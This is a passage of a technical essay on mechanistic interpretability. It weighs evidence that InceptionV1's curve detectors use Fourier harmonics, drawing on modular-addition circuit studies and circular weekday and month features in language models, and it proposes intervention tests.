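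A later neuron could read the second harmonic by giving equal weights to curve detectors that prefer opposite orientations. With 20° bumps, the sum of two such detectors' responses has about 80% of its variance in the second harmonic and 18% in the fourth. The same weights can also be described as making the later neuron respond to a curve facing either way.

The order of the layers creates another difficulty. A neuron can take input only from earlier layers, and neurons in the same layer as the curve block are among those whose activity the block summarises. Many of InceptionV1's line detectors are in conv2d2, two layers before the ten curve neurons. If the block describes 3b, information flows from those line detectors to the curves, so the detectors can't be reading from the block. Fel and colleagues don't specify the block's layer, but their explanation could at best apply to line neurons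 in later layers.

Only the input weights could show that a later neuron takes input from this subspace. For each candidate neuron, one would split the weights into a part inside the block's subspace and a part outside it, then calculate the input that each harmonic contributes through each part. If the claim is right, most of the neuron's input from a rotating curve should come through the block, mainly in the second harmonic, and the odd harmonics should almost cancel. For a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 window, the calculation must sum over all positions, because odd harmonics could cancel between positions without cancelling at any one of them.

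The part outside the block matters because it contains at least 26% of the curve response's variance, and because a line neuron might get its input from earlier line detectors instead. Fel and colleagues report no such measurement, so the shared period is their only evidence.

### Choosing between the units

Fel and colleagues argue that the large number of SAE curve features is an artefact of the featurizer. Their case is good, because an SAE's loss favours splitting even a perfect circle into pieces, and the number of pieces depends on the dictionary size. A BSF also has a bias, towards keeping a manifold together, because using 16 directions within a block counts as using only one block. Still, it could have split the curve response between several blocks, so finding a single block active at every orientation is informative.

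They apply the same criticism to neurons, which they say give a fractured view of one continuous manifold. The criticism is less convincing here because the neurons' localised tuning curves belong to the trained network and were not produced by a featurizer.

Neurons also have a causal role that the other units lack, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons receive inputs of 1 and −1, the ReLU returns 1 and 0. If it acted along axes turned by 45°, the same input could lie entirely along one positive axis and pass through unchanged. Any explanation of how 3b produces its curve response therefore has to include the neurons. The next layer is less tied to individual neurons, since it can take any weighted sum of their activations.

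The main argument for blocks is that they describe activations more compactly. Fel and colleagues measure this by *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a given accuracy. The total covers the list of active units, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the bits needed to encode the dictionary.

For example, suppose that an SAE has 32,768 directions and represents a curve with two of them. Naming the two takes about 29 bits. If the same directions form 8,192 blocks of four, naming one block takes 13 bits. This saves 16 bits but means transmitting four coordinates instead of two, so it uses fewer bits overall only if each extra coordinate takes fewer than 8 bits. With blocks of 16, naming a block takes 11 bits, and each of the 14 extra coordinates would have to take less than about 1.3 bits. Coordinates that hardly vary take very few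 bits, but larger blocks don't always reduce the total.

When reconstructions explained 80% of the variance in DINOv3's activations, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and level of sparsity the researchers tried. Reconstructions this accurate support classification and segmentation almost as well as the original activations. The best block size was between two and four, and it fell as the dictionary grew. Blocks also gave smoother maps of where each feature is active in an image. With 64 active blocks, the maps for blocks of four were about five times as smooth as those for single directions. This is expected if a single block can follow a change that would otherwise pass from one direction to the next.

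None of these measurements used InceptionV1, where the curve block has 16 dimensions, well above the best size on DINOv3. A block of four dimensions could hold the planes of only two harmonics. The first two harmonics make up 77% of the variance in the curve block's contribution, so a smaller block might give a shorter description length even though it would lose the third harmonic. Measuring description length on InceptionV1 with several block sizes would show whether including the higher harmonics reduces it.

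Description length also counts only activations, while a circuit includes weights. When the weights have rotational symmetry, switching from neurons to harmonics shortens their description only if some gains are close to zero.

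## Testing whether a network uses the harmonics

Researchers have followed Fourier components from the input to the answer in networks that do modular addition, and have shown that the answer depends on them. Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $P$. If $P=113$, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Fel and colleagues point out that language models show a similar Fourier structure when they do such sums. The evidence from addition is much stronger than any available for curves, and it gives a good idea of what the evidence for curves is missing.

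### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to compute $a+b$ modulo $P=113$, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network receives $a$ and $b$ as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in its input makes 3 closer to 4 than to 90. It outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. At first it memorised the training pairs and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it answered nearly all the remaining pairs correctly.

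They found that the trained network works as follows.

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the pair $\cos\omega_ka$ and $\sin\omega_ka$, with $\omega_k=2\pi k/113$. The network does this for several frequencies at once.
2. It adds the two angles. This takes products, because $\cos\omega_k(a+b)=\cos\omega_ka\cos\omega_kb-\sin\omega_ka\sin\omega_kb$. A similar identity gives the sine.
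3. For each possible answer $c$, it calculates $\cos\omega_k(a+b-c)$. This is only a weighted sum of the two results from step 2, with weights $\cos\omega_kc$ and $\sin\omega_kc$.
4. It adds up these waves over all its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

Every wave equals 1 at the correct answer, while at other answers their values mostly differ. The network in the paper relies on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For a wrong answer that is off by 8, the wave with frequency 14 has a value of 0.998, so it barely distinguishes that answer from the correct one. The other four waves have values of −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42, so with equal weights the total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

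### How Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm

The first evidence came from the weights. A Fourier transform of the input weights over the 113 symbols gave sizeable values at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network seem to use five of them. The matrix of weights from the ReLU neurons to the scores lies almost entirely in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole matrix.

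The activations matched as well. Along each of the ten directions, the predicted $\cos\omega_k(a+b)$ or $\sin\omega_k(a+b)$ explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activity.

The formula in step 4 also explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Replacing those scores with the formula's reduced the test loss from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$, so the remaining 5% was slightly increasing the loss.

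Finally, the researchers removed the five key frequencies, and performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead improved performance slightly. They also repeated both removals during training and found that the Fourier mechanism had been growing steadily well before the network's test accuracy jumped.

The removals matter because tidy weights can suggest the wrong algorithm. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) criticises an earlier account of modular addition for inferring the algorithm mainly from each neuron's weights having a single frequency. Researchers have also disagreed about networks that learn to combine permutations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) recounts that one group explained these networks with a generalised form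 of the Fourier method, but another group trained networks under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

### How ReLU neurons multiply

Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the ReLU neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons produce the products in step 2. Yip and colleagues worked this out for a simpler transformer with $P=59$, which can only average its two inputs before the ReLU. For one frequency, the average of the cosines is

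$$\tfrac12(\cos\omega a+\cos\omega b)=\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}.$$

This contains the sum $a+b$, but at half the required angle, $\omega(a+b)/2$. The ReLU doubles the angle by creating a second harmonic, which is a wave in $\omega(a+b)$.

The neurons' weights isolate this harmonic. Leaving aside the factor that depends on $a-b$, a neuron with phase $\phi$ computes $\max(0,\cos(\omega(a+b)/2+\phi))$, and its weight to answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(\omega c+2\phi)$. The output phase is twice the input phase. With many neurons whose phases spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

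$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\!\Big(0,\cos\big(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\phi\big)\Big)\cos(\omega c+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

The other harmonics that the ReLU creates average out to zero. In the trained network, the actual sum differed from the integral by only 3–5%. Yip and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on this error from the weights, without running the network on every input. The bound holds for all inputs but is loose, at 48–70%.

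He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested the role of the ReLU more directly. They trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons with $P=23$ and then swapped the ReLU for other functions without retraining. The ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, is the sum of an odd part, $\tfrac12x$, and an even part, $\tfrac12|x|$, and only the even part can double the angle. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|x|$ or $x^2$ but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with $x$ or $x^3$, which have no even part.

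Their analysis also explains why these networks need many neurons and frequencies. One neuron's vote for an answer contains the right wave plus two others that depend on the neuron's phase, and those cancel across neurons with evenly spread phases. A further error survives. When the activation function is $x^2$, the factor that depends on $a-b$ is squared, and

$$\cos^2\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\cos\omega(a+b-c)=\tfrac12\cos\omega(a+b-c)+\tfrac14\cos\omega(2a-c)+\tfrac14\cos\omega(2b-c).$$

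Summing this over all frequencies gives false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$, each half as high as the correct peak. The network still outputs the correct answer because the correct peak is the highest.

Yip and colleagues found that neurons in their ReLU network partly compensate for a related weakness. The main signal for a frequency is proportional to $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$, so it vanishes when the two angles are half a turn apart. Most neurons also have a small second harmonic, a component at twice their main frequency. They derived from its phase that it contributes in proportion to $-\cos\omega(a-b)\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which supports the correct answer most strongly where the main signal vanishes. Removing this harmonic would be a simple further test, since the errors should then concentrate on pairs whose angles are nearly opposite.

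### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, extended this kind of test to language models, which had not been trained specifically to add. They found that the days of the week and the months lie on circles in the models' activations, and asked the models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly.

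To test whether the models use the circles, the researchers took the activation for a question about one day, such as Monday, and moved it to another day's point on the circle. They also set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all the questions, so that information about the original day stored elsewhere could not interfere. In the early layers, this shifted the scores towards the new day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the layer's entire activation did.

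They then moved the activation to points at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. They concluded from Mistral's resulting answers that the angle encodes the day.

GPT-2 also has circles for days and months in its activations, but it got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, no better than guessing. So a clean circle doesn't mean the network can use it for a task.

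The experiment tested only the first harmonic, since the researchers moved the activation around a plain circle and averaged away everything else. In the word embeddings that Karkada and colleagues and Storan and colleagues studied, the months also have a second harmonic. If Mistral's activations have one too, the intervention kept most of its effect on the answers without it. But neighbouring weekdays are 51° apart on the circle, so the task doesn't require the fine distinctions that recognising curves might.

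### Why curves are a different case

Modular addition needs something like step 2, because no weighted sum of $\cos\omega a$ and $\cos\omega b$ gives $\cos\omega(a+b)$. A curve detector can work without it, because it only has to respond to one range of orientations, and a weighted sum of lines and smaller curves followed by a threshold is enough for that. *Curve Circuits* built working detectors this way. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task".

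Some visual tasks involve two angles, such as judging whether two neighbouring curves have the same orientation. A network could do this with products, or it could use one neuron for each orientation and add up their outputs, much as InceptionV1's circle neurons combine curves at many orientations.

A spectrum concentrated on a few frequencies is also more surprising for addition than for vision. Every frequency is equally good for addition when $P$ is prime, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant turns one frequency into another. McCracken et al. relabel the numbers in this way for each neuron so that its frequency becomes 1, and the neurons' activity patterns then look alike. He et al. show that the random starting weights largely determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. There is no reason for such a network to have only five frequencies unless it computes with them.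 In vision, any smooth response to curves has most of its variance in the lowest harmonics, whether or not anything uses them.

Fel and colleagues report no intervention on single harmonics in InceptionV1 and describe all their work on that network as statistical. They did intervene in SDXL, an image generator. They prompted it for a pretzel and fixed one block's contribution at different points for four generation steps, and the picture changed with the point they chose. This shows that position within a block can affect a network's output, which makes it more plausible that the curve block affects InceptionV1's output too. But the experiment used a different network and moved whole blocks rather than individual harmonics.

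### What a later layer could gain from higher harmonics

One possible benefit is finer discrimination. Weighting each harmonic's variance by $n^2$, as for the raw response, gives the curve block's sensitivity to a small turn, measured as a squared change:

| Harmonic | Share of variance | $n^2$ × share | Share of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9% | 58.9 | 17% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 73.2 | 21% |
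| 3 | 12.0% | 108.0 | 30% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 115.2 | 32% |

The first harmonic accounts for most of the variance but only about 17% of the total sensitivity of the first four harmonics. If a later layer used only the first harmonic, the difference it received between two curves 5° apart would be about 41% as large as if it used all four, since $\sqrt{0.17}\approx0.41$. Larger weights could compensate, but they would also amplify everything else in the same plane, such as differences in texture.

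The calculation probably overstates the benefit, because some of the high harmonics come from jagged tuning curves. Jaggedness that differs from one curve to the next doesn't help a later layer.

The shape of a later neuron's response can also require higher harmonics. A ReLU neuron that reads only the first harmonic receives a constant plus a single cosine, so its tuning curve can have only one peak. A neuron that responds to a contour whichever way it bends needs two peaks half a turn apart, which require an even harmonic in its input. Weighting two opposite curve detectors equally would supply one.

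### Removing one harmonic

Removing a harmonic from the response to drawn curves needs no featurizer, because the experimenter knows each curve's orientation θ. They can record the layer's response at every orientation, calculate its Fourier series and subtract $u_n\cos n\theta+v_n\sin n\theta$ from the activations at each position. This removes harmonic $n$ and leaves the others unchanged, even if their planes overlap. The experimenter then runs the rest of the network and compares the next layer's tuning curves with the originals.

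If removing a harmonic changes no later neuron much, the network doesn't use that harmonic for these stimuli, however large its share of the variance. If later neurons do change, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose that they take input from individual curve detectors with 20° bumps. Removing harmonic 2 would cut the variance in each neuron's input from the rotating curve by about 30% and distort almost every tuning curve, even though none of these neurons has any special connection to the second harmonic.

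The test therefore looks for selective damage. If a group of neurons loses nearly all its response to curves when harmonic 2 is removed, but almost none when harmonic 1 is removed, those neurons use the second harmonic. If their responses also repeat every 180°, Fel and colleagues' explanation would have good support. If the damage instead follows the harmonic's share of the variance from neuron to neuron, localised tuning is enough to explain it.

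The effect on classification is harder to measure because photographs don't come with a known θ. The experimenter would therefore have to remove the whole plane spanned by $u_n$ and $v_n$, along with anything else that lies in it. Removing other planes with the same variance would show how much accuracy the network loses from damage of that size in general. If removing the harmonic's plane reduced accuracy no more than this, either the label doesn't depend on the harmonic or other parts of the network compensate for its removal.

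Removing the harmonic can also make some activations negative, and the next layer never normally receives negative values. Subtracting a tenth of the harmonic, then a fifth, and so on would show whether the effect grows steadily or appears only once the activations are unlike those the network normally produces.

### Shifting one harmonic

A second intervention changes the phase of one harmonic without changing any amplitudes. The experimenter replaces θ with θ + δ in harmonic $n$ alone. If a neuron depends only on this harmonic, its tuning curve will shift by δ and keep its shape.

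A neuron that reads a localised bump will respond differently if the harmonics shift relative to one another, because a bump depends on several harmonics peaking together. For example, shifting the second harmonic of $\cos\theta+0.5\cos2\theta$ by 90° in $\theta$ replaces its peak of 1.5 with two peaks of 0.75 but leaves the variance unchanged.

One can also rotate the curve block's whole contribution by δ and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, so that the two parts correspond to different orientations. If later neurons' responses match the block's orientation, they get most of their information about orientation from the block, whereas if they match the orientation of the rest, which contains at least 26% of the variance, they get it from there. This would test Fel and colleagues' claim that the network's curve detectors read from one continuous manifold, at least for detectors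 in later layers.

### Weights, activation functions and control networks

We can test this without changing the network by examining the next layer's weights. For a neuron with weight vector $w$, the variance of its input from harmonic $n$ is proportional to $(w\cdot u_n)^2+(w\cdot v_n)^2$, where each dot product is summed over positions before squaring. If the weights pointed in random directions, these variances would on average reproduce the spectrum of the raw response. The weights aren't organised by harmonics if real neurons scatter around that spectrum no more than random ones do. If many neurons get most of their input variance from a single harmonic, the weights are organised by harmonics, although this alone wouldn't show that the label depends on that harmonic.

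In Yip and colleagues' main modular addition network, a single frequency explains more than 98% of the variance in most neurons' output weights. Such a high share is unlikely in InceptionV1, where a neuron that adds two opposite curve detectors with 20° bumps would get about 80% of its input variance from harmonic 2.

The activation function swap used by He and colleagues could also be adapted to vision. The boundary neurons in 3b seem to depend on even harmonics that the ReLU creates in high-low frequency detectors. If so, replacing the ReLU with $|x|/2$ in those detectors should leave the boundary neurons' responses largely intact. Replacing it with $x/2$ should nearly abolish them, because the inputs from opposite detectors would cancel. These predictions assume an idealised circuit, so a partial effect is more likely.

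All these measurements need a comparison with untrained networks. InceptionV1 with random weights would still respond smoothly to a smoothly rotating curve, and its ReLUs would still create harmonics. If its spectrum resembled the trained network's, the drawn curve and the architecture would be enough to explain the harmonics. If the spectra differed, or if only the trained network had neurons that used particular harmonics as input, training would explain the difference.

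Testing other architectures and repeating the training runs would show how general the result is. In modular addition, trained networks vary. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron with a non-constant main frequency had the same main frequency in its input and output. The number of harmonics a network uses can also depend on its architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every available frequency. With more layers or a trainable embedding, networks learn only a few, and that number grows roughly with the logarithm of $P$.

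### Should one start from the weights?

In an online discussion of the paper by Fel and colleagues, a commenter welcomed the move from single directions to subspaces but objected to fitting a dictionary at all. The commenter called the work a clean implementation of a lossy method, and argued that the next step should be to read the exact manifold from the weights instead of ranking approximations to it. They didn't describe how to do this.

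The objection has some merit, because a BSF has to be trained, can split one feature between blocks, and left out at least a quarter of the response in the curve experiment. Weights have none of these problems. They also apply to every input, so Yip and colleagues could calculate a limit on the error without testing every pair of numbers.

But reading the weights was unusually easy in modular addition. Each row of the input weights belongs to a known number, so the researchers knew which variable to use for the Fourier transform. InceptionV1's weights have no labels for orientation, so someone has to show the network curves, or at least decide what counts as a curve, before learning anything about θ from the weights. The curve manifold also depends on the curves' radius, so there isn't one exact manifold to read.

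A fitted dictionary is most useful when nobody knows which variable to look for, and it can find structure that passes a causal test. Engels and colleagues found the plane of the weekday circle in Mistral by grouping similar SAE directions, then fitted a circle within that plane and used it for the same intervention. At the layer where they trained the SAE, the intervention worked slightly less well than it did with a plane fitted using the weekday labels. Two layers earlier, the SAE-derived plane still worked, while the label-fitted plane had almost no effect.

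For curves, θ is already known, so one can take the planes of the harmonics from the raw response and compare them with the next layer's weights without using the dictionary. This avoids most of the disagreement. One would still have to intervene, because even exact weights can include structure that a network doesn't use. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the input weights contained six clear frequencies, but only five seemed to play a significant part in later computation.
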